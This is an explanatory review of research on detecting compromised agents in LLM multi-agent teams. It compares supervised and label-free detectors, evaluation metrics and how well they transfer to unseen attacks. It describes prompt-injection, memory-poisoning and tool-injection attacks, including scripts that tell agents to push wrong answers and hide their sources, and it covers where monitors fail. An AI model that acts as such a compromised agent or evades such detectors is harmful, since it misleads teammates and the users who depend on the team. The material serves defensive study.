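# Adversary labels and label-free training in defences against malicious agents in LLM teams

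## What is a malicious agent in an LLM team, and what is an adversary label?

An LLM team, or multi-agent system, is a group of agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. Businesses already let such agents write and run code, schedule cloud operations and manage financial workflows (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*). Because the agents build on one another's output, one compromised agent can spoil the others' work. Many defences learn to spot such an agent from recorded conversations in which somebody has marked which agents are compromised. These marks are called adversary labels. They are plentiful in the laboratory but rare outside it, so newer methods try to work without them.

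### The team as a graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team as a communication graph. Each agent is a point, and a link runs from one agent to another if the second receives the first one's messages. Each agent has an underlying model, a role, a memory (earlier exchanges and stored knowledge) and tools, such as a web search. In each round, an agent receives the question, its standing instructions and the output of the agents that link to it, and then writes its own answer with reasons. After the last round, the team chooses a single answer, often by majority vote.

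Experiments mostly use four graph shapes. In a chain, messages pass down a line of agents. In a star, all messages go through a central agent. A tree branches, and a random graph has links chosen at random.

Suppose a team of eight agents is asked a commonsense question from the benchmark CSQA: "John was an aristocratic fox hunter. Where might he live?" The right option is England, but someone has compromised agents 1, 2 and 3, and they argue for New Hampshire, one of the wrong options. These numbers match common practice. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on teams of eight, and *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compromises exactly three agents in its tests. If the other five agents answer England, the team is right by five votes to three. If one of them switches to New Hampshire, the vote is tied, and if two switch, New Hampshire has the majority.

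### Three ways to compromise an agent

A malicious agent is one that someone has made work against the task or the user by setting or altering its prompt, memory, tools or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of the experiments use the same three attacks, none of which changes the weights.

Prompt injection changes the text that steers the agent. In the multiple-choice experiments, the altered instructions direct the agent to defend a particular wrong answer and persuade the others to accept it. Memory poisoning plants false records in what an agent remembers or looks up. The word "malicious" fits this attack a little less well. In Wang and colleagues' version, the compromised agent is told to answer from the documents supplied and convince the others, but the documents are false. Its prompt contains no hostile instruction, so the agent is malicious only in its effect on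 the team.

In a tool attack, the text a tool returns contains a planted instruction, and the compromised agent passes that instruction to other agents. The attack succeeds if they act on it, so there may be no wrong answer in the multiple-choice sense.

Real systems face many more threats than the three standard attacks. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for a small non-profit, list 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories, which include data leakage, false identity and the timing of human approvals. A generative model drafted the candidate threats and a certified practitioner reviewed them, so the list doesn't show how often each threat occurs. Still, a defence that stops all three standard attacks has been tested against only a small part of the list.

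### How one wrong answer spreads

An agent that has not been attacked can still give up a correct answer because of another agent's message. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question and evidence with and without such a message. Of 2,667 answers that the receiving model got right alone, the message overturned 297 (11%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst pairing of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers audited, the new answer was the sender's specific wrong answer. These wrong answers were ordinary errors, and no attacker was arguing for them. Describing the message as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's work made no detectable difference.

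The effect can compound over several rounds. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes such cascades to agents treating peer output as a premise, to repetition, and to storing and reusing unchecked claims.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put this into a simple formula. Let β be the chance that one neighbour holding an error passes it on in a given round. If an agent has k such neighbours, and each acts independently, the chance that it adopts the error is

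1 − (1 − β)^k.

For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, the researchers fitted a value of 0.37 for β, the chance that an agent adopts an error from one wrong neighbour. Two wrong neighbours raise the chance to 60%, and three raise it to 75%. An agent that adopts the error can then pass it on in the next round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the error between rounds. An error grows at first if β times the graph's spectral radius (a measure of how strongly its links reinforce one another) exceeds δ. In a team of eight where everyone reads everyone, the spectral radius is 7, so the product is about 2.6, well above the fitted recovery rates of 0 to 0.025.

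The formula, which makes spread look nearly unstoppable, probably overstates the spread in the fox-hunter team. It has no separate term for neighbours that argue for England, so their influence can enter only through the recovery rate. Wang and colleagues measured a slower rise on CSQA. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a random graph without a defence, the share of wrong answers rose from 29% before any exchange to 45%, 52% and 54% over three rounds.

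An attacker's position also affects how far a false claim spreads. Xie and colleagues planted one false notice in six popular agent frameworks, and in five of them it eventually reached every agent. In a star-shaped team built with the framework LangGraph, a false notice planted at the centre reached the whole team, while one planted at the edge reached 9.7%. In *Colosseum* (2026), a study of agents that schedule meetings, belief in a false claim rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries across most graph shapes, though the schedules were affected less than the beliefs.

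Passing messages between agents can reduce errors as well as multiply them. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three agents revised an answer in turn, and the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues wrote their false notice into one agent's standing instructions, where revision could not remove it, whereas nothing in the three-agent chains made an agent keep repeating a mistake.

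### What a label marks

An adversary label is a record, available during training, of which agent or message is malicious. In Wang and colleagues' method, each agent is labelled 1 if it was attacked and 0 if it was not. The experimenters know these labels with certainty because they planted the attackers themselves.

Labelling agents is simple until the second round. Suppose agent 5 first gives the correct answer, England, then reads the messages from agents 1, 2 and 3 and switches to New Hampshire. Nobody tampered with agent 5, but its output now does the same damage as an attacker's. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent infected if it was not attacked and was right at the start but is wrong later. It gives every agent two labels, one for attack and one for infection, and the infection label can change from round to round. After three rounds, the attack success rate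 was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks when the researchers dealt with only the attackers than when they also dealt with infected agents.

Their definition, however, depends only on the outcome, so an agent that abandons the right answer on its own also counts as infected. Gong and colleagues' controls give some idea of how often this might happen. On database questions, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers when it saw another agent's message and 2 when it only got a second attempt. Most reversals therefore follow from the message, but a few infection labels will be wrong. An agent that was wrong from the start, and that the attackers' messages keep wrong, never receives the label.

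Researchers disagree about which agents the existing labels cover. Wang and colleagues describe a set of attacked agents that grows from round to round, which suggests that it includes converts. Zhou and colleagues interpret the same method's labels as covering only the original attackers. Agent 5 would be labelled 1 by round two under the first reading but would keep its label of 0 under the second.

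Labels can also apply to messages, steps, claims or whole runs instead of agents. Message labels could mark agent 5's first message as fine and its second as bad. A step label would mark one action, such as a single tool call. Xie and colleagues' system labels individual claims as supported, contradicted or undecided, so it need not reject everything around a false claim. A label on a whole run shows only that some agent in the conversation was compromised, not which one.

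Finer labels take more work and still leave some problems unsolved. Gong and colleagues studied messages from the model Kimi K2.6 whose final answers were wrong. These messages lowered the receiving model's score by 22.8 points on questions it could already solve, but raised it by 19.1 points on questions it could not, because the reasoning contained useful steps before the wrong conclusion. Labelling the whole message as bad discards those steps along with the wrong answer.

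### Scores for detectors and scores for attacks

A separate model usually turns each answer into an embedding before the detector processes it. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds, that represents the text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. The detector then computes an anomaly score, which measures how far an agent departs from the detector's definition of normal.

Miao and colleagues use a compact version, the negative of an agent's average similarity to all the embeddings in the team, including its own. A higher score means the agent is more anomalous. If two answers on the same side have a similarity of 0.9, answers on opposite sides have 0.3, and each answer has 1 with itself, the five England agents score −0.69 and the three New Hampshire agents score −0.54, so the attackers stand out. If two of the five England agents then switch to New Hampshire, the three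 still answering England become the anomalies. The score measures how much an agent differs from the rest of the team, so it can flag correct agents when the majority is wrong. Miao and colleagues first pass the embeddings through a trained network, which changes the numbers but leaves the score relative to the team. They also intend the detector to run straight after the first answers, before the error spreads.

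Researchers commonly judge a detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious case above a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose a detector gives the three attackers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the other five agents 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacker scores higher in 12 of the 15 possible pairs of one attacker and one normal agent, so the AUC is 80%.

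An AUC of 80% does not mean that the detector catches 80% of attackers. Miao and colleagues' detector flags the three agents with the highest scores, here two attackers and one innocent agent. The usual next step is link pruning, which cuts a flagged agent's message links so that its output no longer reaches the others. Here, pruning would cut off the innocent agent, which was correct, and leave one attacker connected.

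Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR), which measures the damage, as the proportion of agents that show malicious or incorrect behaviour, normally after three rounds. The count seems to exclude the attackers. If it included three attackers who are always wrong in a team of eight, the rate could never drop below 37.5%, yet Miao and colleagues report 9.83% for an undefended chain on school mathematics problems. On that reading, if two of the five unattacked agents finish with New Hampshire and a third picks Arkansas by its own mistake, the ASR is three out of five, or 60%.

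As the third agent shows, ASR as used here includes honest mistakes, so it does not fall to zero when there is no attack. In a test without attackers, Miao and colleagues' undefended teams reached 90% accuracy on one batch of CSQA questions, so one team answer in ten was still wrong. In Wang and colleagues' CSQA runs, the ASR for individual agents was already 29% before they exchanged any messages. With the defence in place, it was between 27.5% and 32% after three rounds, depending on the graph. This means that almost nothing spread, although a 29% "attack success rate" would suggest a poor defence to a reader who didn't know the baseline. The baseline for tool attacks with the same model is much lower, around 3%, because an agent rarely carries out a planted instruction by accident.

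ASR also differs from the team's final result. In Zhou and colleagues' CSQA runs with GPT-4o-mini and without a defence, ASR rose from 36% to 59% between the first and third rounds, while majority-vote accuracy fell from 65% to 42%.

### What a defence can learn from

Defences differ in what their developers must have before deployment. The example column returns to the team of eight.

| Training signal | What the developer has | Example |
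|---|---|---|
| Full labels | A mark for every agent in every training run | Agents 1, 2 and 3 are malicious; 4 to 8 are not |
| A few labels | Marks for a small share of the runs | 20 marked runs out of 1,000 |
| Clean runs only | Conversations in which no agent is believed to be malicious | Past runs of the team before the attack |
| No training data | A ready-made model and written instructions | A reviewer agent checks each message |
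| Reward | A number after each answer or action | 1 if the team answers England, otherwise 0 |

A defence is supervised if it trains on any adversary labels, even a few. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues both need full labels. Label-free training uses no adversary labels, though it may still use clean runs, artificial corruption or a reward. Miao and colleagues, for example, train on clean runs.

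"Label-free" training can still rely on other kinds of labels. Someone has to vouch that the clean runs contain no malicious agent, which amounts to labelling each whole conversation. The reward in the example depends on knowing that the answer is England.

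## How do defences learn from labelled adversaries?

The standard example of a supervised defence is G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2025 and presented at the ACL conference that July. It classifies agents using a detector that estimates each one's probability of being an attacker from what the agents have written and who sent it to whom. Researchers still use G-Safeguard as a baseline. For example, *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapts it to agents that produce recommendations.

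### From messages to a probability

G-Safeguard runs at the end of every round. It embeds each agent's answers so far and the messages sent along each link. A learned function then merges the messages on a link, however many there are, into one vector.

These lists go into a graph neural network, which updates the numbers at each point of a graph using the numbers at neighbouring points. Write h_i for agent i's list and e_ij for the list on the link between agents i and j. One layer of the network computes

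new h_i = COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ij)}),

where j runs over the agents that send messages to i. The function ψ mixes a sender's list with the link's list, AGGR pools the results from all the senders, and COMB merges that pool with the agent's own list. Training sets the weights inside these functions. A second layer repeats the step with the updated lists, so in a chain the numbers for agent 3 then also reflect what agent 1 wrote.

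The neighbours matter because an attacker and an agent it has convinced can write very similar messages. Suppose, to simplify, that an embedding is a single number for how insistent a message is. In the fox-hunter team, agent 2 (an attacker) has 0.9 and agent 5 (a convinced agent) has 0.8. If the agents that write to agent 2 average 0.3 and those that write to agent 5 average 0.9, agent 5 is probably repeating what it heard, while agent 2's insistence did not come from the messages it received. The network can learn from comparisons of this kind, even though no single number in a real embedding has such a neat meaning.

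Finally, a classifier turns each agent's updated list into a score z, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Agents that the detector flags lose their outgoing links for the next round but can still receive messages.

These defences act after the agents have spoken. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the detector identifies an attacker, other agents may already have accepted its answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *SAIGuard* that some damage is irreversible, such as a tool call that leaks private data, and that cutting off an agent at the centre of a team can also block useful information.

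### One labelled agent in training

The weights start out useless, and the labels correct them. For an agent with label y (1 for an attacker, 0 otherwise) and predicted probability p, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

and training lowers its average over agents and rounds.

For agent 1, an attacker, y = 1 and the second term vanishes. If the untrained network gives it a 0.2 probability of being an attacker, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The slope of the loss with respect to the score z is p − y, here −0.8. Because the slope is negative, a higher z would lower the loss, so training shifts the weights to raise z. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the slope is −0.1, so this agent has little further influence on the weights.

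Agent 4 is innocent. If its probability also starts at 0.2, its loss is 0.22 and its slope is +0.2, so training pushes the probability down slightly. If agent 1 were mislabelled as innocent, a probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 2.30, and training would push it down hard. The conversation is the same under either label, and only the label determines which way the weights move.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, the label y is indexed by agent but not by round. This supports the narrower reading, in which only the original attackers are labelled 1.

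### Where the labels come from

Each agent's label records whether the experimenters made it an attacker, so nobody marks these agents by hand. Wang and colleagues took questions from CSQA, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They generated graphs at five densities, from a fifth of the possible links to all of them, combined them with the questions and drew 800 of the combinations at random. In each run they assigned the attacker's role to certain agents and recorded the conversation. A team of eight that talks for three rounds yields 24 labelled examples, and a script can produce as many more as the budget for model calls allows.

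The tool attacks use InjecAgent, a collection of tool outputs with hidden instructions, and the memory attacks follow the PoisonRAG setup. In both cases, the researchers again chose the attackers.

Later papers describe this labelling loosely. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, write that G-Safeguard trains on "manually labeled normal and attack instances", and Shi and colleagues refer to "annotated" runs. Annotation takes almost no effort in the laboratory, although both descriptions suggest that it is the laborious part.

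Miao and colleagues point out that real attacks are sparse and camouflaged, so a deployer has few confirmed cases to learn from. Simulated attacks follow a handful of scripts. On CSQA and MMLU, the attacker is told that the answer it has received is definitely right and that it must not reveal the answer's source. On GSM8K, it is told to contradict the other agents even when they are correct. The labels from these runs are perfectly accurate about which agents received a script, but they cannot show whether a real intruder would write the same way.

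Protecting a different kind of system also requires simulating attacks in it. The adaptation of G-Safeguard to recommendation agents kept the original procedure of collecting labelled data and then training the network on it.

### What G-Safeguard achieved

The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' attack success rates, in per cent. They trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, so the results for other models depend partly on how well the detector transfers to them.

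| Attack and benchmark | Model and graph | Before any exchange | Three rounds, no defence | Three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | DeepSeek-V3, random | 23.8 | 76.3 | 32.2 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | LLaMA-3.1-70B, random | 18.8 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | GPT-4o, chain | 14.2 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | GPT-4o-mini, tree | 4.2 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
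| Tool attack, InjecAgent | Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 5.8 | 20.8 | 29.2 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | DeepSeek-V3, tree | 24.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | LLaMA-3.1-70B, star | 8.5 | 50.6 | 20.2 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 11.1 | 50.9 | 38.6 |

The defence works well on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaged over models, it lowers the rate on CSQA by about 18 points in chains and trees and by about 25 points in stars and random graphs, where an undefended error spreads further. The paper's abstract mentions a recovery of over 40%, but only three of the 40 combinations of model, graph and multiple-choice benchmark reach that figure, all with DeepSeek-V3.

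The GSM8K results are weak evidence for or against the detector. In the GPT-4o chain, the rate falls from 14.2% to 10.8% with no defence, because agents that compare their working correct one another faster than the attackers can mislead them. This leaves little spread for a defence to prevent, so most changes on this benchmark are only a few points, and a few are in the wrong direction.

G-Safeguard's real failures were against tool attacks. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack success rate after three rounds was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four graph shapes. The percentages for the chain fit counts out of 120 agent answers, so the rise from 20.8% to 29.2% amounts to ten answers. That would be weak evidence on its own, but a rise in all four shapes is harder to dismiss. With DeepSeek-V3, the defence helped a great deal in stars and random graphs but not in trees. For the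 DeepSeek-V3 chain, the paper's summary table shows no change (42.7% both times), while its round-by-round table shows a rise to 50.9%. These failures may have occurred because the detector, which was trained on another model's conversations, cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped the rest.

Some of the successes are also less clear than they look. In the LLaMA star under tool attack, the rate after three rounds was 70.7% without G-Safeguard and 49.1% with it. But the rates were already 49.1% and 38.8% before the agents exchanged any messages, so about half of the 22-point gap existed before G-Safeguard could act.

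The researchers chose tool cases from InjecAgent that fail against GPT-4o-mini, which probably helps explain why that model starts near 3% in the chain while LLaMA-3.1-70B starts at 50%.

### SentinelNet puts the labels on answers

G-Safeguard is a single detector that watches the whole team. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) instead gives each protected agent its own detector, a language model with three billion parameters that scores every incoming message. In each round, the protected agent blacklists the k agents with the lowest scores, even when nobody in the team is malicious, and ignores them from then on.

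The training data come from simulated debates between five agents under three kinds of attack. In one, two attackers use rhetoric to persuade three honest agents. In another, NetSafe, a single attacker exploits the shape of the graph. In the adversary-in-the-middle attack, misleading content is inserted into the messages between agents. The debates cover questions from MMLU, CSQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and yield over 100,000 training pairs.

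The labels don't simply record who the attacker was. Feng and Pan compare final answers with the answer key. Each training example then contains the question, a summary of the debate, a "chosen" response that is correct, a "rejected" response that is wrong or misleading, and a reference answer with an explanation. If R is the detector's score, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

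where σ is the sigmoid function again. Suppose the detector gives a message arguing for England 1.5 and one arguing for New Hampshire 0.5. The difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Only the difference counts, so the detector learns to rank messages within a debate and needs no absolute standard of trustworthiness.

A second term compares the chosen response with the reference in the same way. Feng and Pan describe it as keeping good responses close to the facts. The printed formula differs slightly from this description because the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises above the reference's, which rewards exceeding the reference rather than matching it.

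SentinelNet needs simulated attacks, an answer key and written reference answers. An attacker's lie and an honest agent's mistake can both be labelled "rejected". The method is a borderline case of a supervised defence, because its labels mark bad messages and "bad" largely means "wrong". The distinction between malicious and wrong messages hardly matters for a team that answers exam questions, but it would matter if an attacker gave correct answers while leaking data.

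Feng and Pan tested SentinelNet on teams of five honest and three malicious agents. Its detection accuracy ranged from 85.9% on CSQA to 92.1% on a medical benchmark, compared with 68% to 73% for G-Safeguard. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones, or roughly one honest agent flagged for every two teams and one attacker missed for every three. Feng and Pan report "near-perfect detection" in the abstract, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless it counts every attacker caught at any point over two rounds.

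The tests also included three attacks that Feng and Pan had kept out of training. After three rounds, team accuracy reached 90% to 94% under the familiar attacks and 83% to 88% under the new ones, compared with 97% to 98% with no attack. The detector made each round about 5% longer.

The results are harder to interpret because the honest debaters ran on Qwen2.5-72B and the attackers on Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger model. If the training debates used the same pairing, wrong answers came disproportionately from Qwen3-235B, and the detector could have learned to recognise that model's style along with its bad arguments.

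### INFA-Guard labels the converts too

INFA-Guard, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps G-Safeguard's graph approach but needs both an attack label and an infection label for every agent in every round. The attack label comes from the role the experimenters assigned to the agent, while the infection label also depends on whether the agent's answers are correct. An answer key determines this for multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o-mini compares the free-text answers in memory attacks with the correct ones.

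Because infection is a change over time, the detector receives each agent's latest embedding, the difference from the previous round, and the average over all rounds. Separate parts of the network handle early and late rounds. Two classifiers, each with its own cross-entropy loss, then give a probability of attack and a probability of infection.

A third term in the loss uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. For each agent it equals

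P_inf × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²,

where P_inf is the agent's own infection probability, and A and B are the highest attack and infection probabilities among its neighbours. Say agent 5 has an infection probability of 0.8. If one neighbour has an attack probability of 0.9 and no neighbour's infection probability exceeds 0.1, the term is 0.006. If both A and B are 0.1, it rises to 0.52, and training will lower agent 5's infection probability or raise a neighbour's. The term works against the infection label when an agent drops the right answer on its own: the label marks it as infected, but the term pushes the network to clear it.

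The response to a detection also differs. INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least suspicious, so the graph keeps its links. A language model rewrites the replies of suspected converts. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for GPT-4o-mini teams in random graphs after three rounds.

| Attack and benchmark | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
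|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

The gains are largest for tool and memory attacks and absent on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues also tested teams built on the larger model Qwen3-235B. In these teams, the untrained defence AgentSafe, which restricts information flow and checks identities, cut the rate for tool attacks to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. On CSQA, however, AgentSafe barely helped, with a rate of 75.8% compared with 79.3% for no defence.

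The extra labels determine which agents INFA-Guard repairs, but a good part of its advantage probably comes from the repair itself. The model that rewrites the replies is GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects. It is instructed to "give the correct answer", so on a quiz question it can solve the problem itself. When Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the repair step did the most harm.

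### Why train on labels at all?

Supervised training is attractive because the detector learns directly from the labels which differences matter. Agents in a team differ in role, message length, style, confidence and conclusion, and a detector trained without labels needs some assumption about which of these differences are suspicious. Pan and colleagues' detector, for instance, relies on the common assumption that most agents in a conversation are benign, and measures how far each one strays from the team's average.

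That assumption fails in the fox-hunter team once two honest agents have switched sides and England is the minority answer. A supervised detector can train on this situation. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are labelled 1, as attackers, and the three England agents are labelled 0, so flagging the minority increases the loss. Over many such runs, training shifts the weights away from disagreement with the group and towards whatever does separate the attackers, which nobody has to specify.

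Labels also help when malicious and ordinary messages differ only slightly. Pan and colleagues note that a malicious instruction may occupy only a few words of an otherwise ordinary message, so it may hardly change the embedding of the whole text. A general distance measure would give more weight to a change of topic. If the small change appears regularly in agents labelled 1 and rarely in the others, cross-entropy training can amplify it until it determines the classification.

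## What does dependence on labels cost in deployment?

A detector trained on labels learns what separates the attackers in its training data from everyone else. A deployer needs it to catch attackers who aren't in that data, and this is hard for four reasons. The next attack may be of a kind that nobody labelled. Real attacks are rare and disguised, so there are few to learn from. Attackers and honest agents both change their behaviour over time. And when a company moves its agents to a new language model, the labelled conversations may no longer show how the team talks.

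### An attack of a kind nobody labelled

Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on teams under prompt injection, then tested it on teams under memory attack, using CSQA questions. They ran the same test on BlindGuard, their own label-free detector, which trains only on clean runs. The table compares these results with those of their main experiment, where G-Safeguard was trained on labelled memory attacks. Each pair of numbers is the AUC followed by the ASR after three rounds, in per cent.

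| Graph | No defence (ASR only) | G-Safeguard trained on memory attacks | G-Safeguard trained on prompt injection | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26.67 | 94.67 / 7.67 | 59.56 / 19.00 | 73.33 / 9.00 |
| Tree | 21.33 | 93.78 / 6.67 | 60.44 / 16.70 | 78.67 / 8.00 |
| Star | 27.00 | 96.44 / 1.67 | 64.00 / 10.67 | 75.56 / 7.33 |
| Random | 24.00 | 95.56 / 5.00 | 60.44 / 13.33 | 78.22 / 13.33 |

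G-Safeguard's AUC was 93.78% to 96.44% when its training labels came from the attack being tested. With labels from the other attack, its AUC was 59.56% to 64.00%, closer to chance than to its former score. BlindGuard scored 73.33% to 78.67%, about the same as in the main experiment (72.89% to 76.44%), as expected, since it was not trained on any attack in either case. G-Safeguard went from leading BlindGuard by about 20 points to trailing it by about 15.

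The attackers' scripts may explain this. A detector that has learned to notice when an agent insists on a claim without support, as in prompt injection, could easily miss an agent that cites documents, even false ones. Miao and colleagues did not examine which cues G-Safeguard used, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The damage figures are less clear. Even with the wrong labels, G-Safeguard lowered the ASR in every graph. BlindGuard lowered it further in chains, trees and stars. In random graphs the two tied at 13.33%, even though BlindGuard's AUC was almost 18 points higher. In the main experiment, BlindGuard's ASR for the same attack and graph was 8.67%, with a slightly lower AUC. The ASR evidently varies by several points for reasons unrelated to detection, so the three-point gap in the star is weak evidence of a real difference.

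The AUC gap is more reliable. All the AUCs in this test are multiples of 1/225, which is consistent with each being an average over 15 teams of eight, with three attackers per team. If the sample was that small, the individual figures are uncertain, but a drop of more than 30 points in all four graphs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Still, this is one test by the rival method's developers, and it covers one pair of attacks in one direction. It also omits training on every known attack at once, which a sensible deployer would do.

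*AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a guard that protects single agents against instructions hidden in data from business software such as Slack and Salesforce. After training on any two of three attack types, it caught 82% to 89% of attacks of the third type. The paper attributes this transfer to surface markers that the three types share, and all three plant an instruction in text that the agent reads. The result may not extend to attacks such as placing a false document in an agent's memory, since the document need not contain any instruction.

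How well a detector handles unseen attacks also depends on what it reads. In *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, Iyer (2026) held out one family of attacks at a time from a set of 2,500 simulated traces (records of what an agent did). A detector based mainly on keywords had an AUC of 78% on unseen social engineering, which works by persuasion, but 39% on unseen tool hijacking. An AUC below 50% means the detector tended to rank attacks as safer than normal behaviour. Iyer then reduced each trace to a sequence of nine symbols for events such as a tool call, a result or a reply. The AUC rose to 85% on tool hijacking but fell to 67% on social engineering.

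These gains may not hold outside the simulation. The nine-symbol detector scored 97% on a catch-all class of "unknown" attacks it had never seen, compared with 93% on familiar ones. That is odd unless the simulator happened to give the unknown attack traces a distinctive pattern.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on the synthetic benchmark AgentDrift and tested them on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The AUCs were 47% to 52%, close to chance. One of these detectors reached 99.6% when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so the sessions do contain enough information to detect the attacks. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful attack, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from the attacks alone. AlignmentCheck,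 a ready-made monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, reached 93.0% without training on either benchmark.

### Other models and larger teams

Detectors trained on labels transfer much better when the attack stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between eight GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it on memory attacks against teams built on other models. It recognised attackers more accurately in teams running LLaMA-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the GPT-4o-mini teams. Accuracy was lower for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though most results were above 75%.

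They also applied the same detector, without retraining, to teams of 20 to 80 agents under prompt injection.

| Agents | ASR after three rounds, no defence (%) | ASR after three rounds, G-Safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.93 | 0 |
| 35 | 26.66 | 3.04 |
| 50 | 23.00 | 3.50 |
| 65 | 50.77 | 11.54 |
| 80 | 22.81 | 2.19 |

The result for 65 agents looks weaker than it is, because 6.92% of the agents in the defended team were already wrong before exchanging any messages. Training on conversations from small teams seems to be enough, so a deployer could avoid the many model calls needed to generate conversations for a team of 80.

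The shape of the graph also matters little. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only records of simulated attacks spreading through random graphs to train the part of their defence that traces an attack's spread. They then used that part unchanged on graphs of other shapes. Under memory attack, the ASR was 5.0% to 6.7% in chains, trees and stars, compared with 7.7% in random graphs.

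The difference probably arises because the attacker's instructions stay the same when the model or the team size changes, while a new type of attack changes the messages themselves. Two models told to defend New Hampshire will probably write similar messages, whether seven other agents are reading or 79. There are exceptions, such as the tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku teams, where G-Safeguard made matters worse. The comparison is also rough because Wang and colleagues reported accuracy and ASR, while Miao and colleagues reported AUC.

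### Rare attacks and false alarms

Every team in Miao and colleagues' tests contains three attackers, whereas most real teams will contain none. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, though it largely determines whether an alarm is worth investigating.

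Let π be the share of sessions that contain an attack, T the share of attacks that the detector catches and F the share of normal sessions that it wrongly flags. The precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of normal sessions has a precision of only 7.5% when 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacked, because it raises 16 true alarms and 196 false ones. If half of the sessions were attacked, it would raise 400 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 80%.

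Abbasi and colleagues obtained almost exactly the first result with a detector that had an AUC of 87.9%. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

False alarms are also a problem for detectors that need no labels. AlignmentCheck's precision at the same attack rate was 9.6% when it ran on an open model. BlindGuard's test procedure, which always flags the three highest-scoring agents, would have even lower precision. If 20 runs in 1,000 had three attackers each, it would flag 3,000 agents, and at most 60 of them could be malicious. Besides wasting an analyst's time, a false alarm in a team silences an honest agent if the defence prunes that agent's links.

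The rarity of real attacks also makes training examples hard to collect. If we assume that 2% of runs contain an attack, finding 1,000 real attacks means reviewing 50,000 runs. Reviewers will also mislabel some disguised attackers as honest. The size of the problem is unknown because Miao and colleagues did not measure how rare or well disguised real attacks are.

### When attackers and honest agents both change

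A detector that starts with good labels can still go out of date. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenEvoShield* that attackers revise their methods when they run into a defence, while honest agents behave differently once the company adds tools, tasks or team members. A detector that adapts slowly to both kinds of change will miss new attacks, but adapting quickly to both may lead it to accept an attack as normal.

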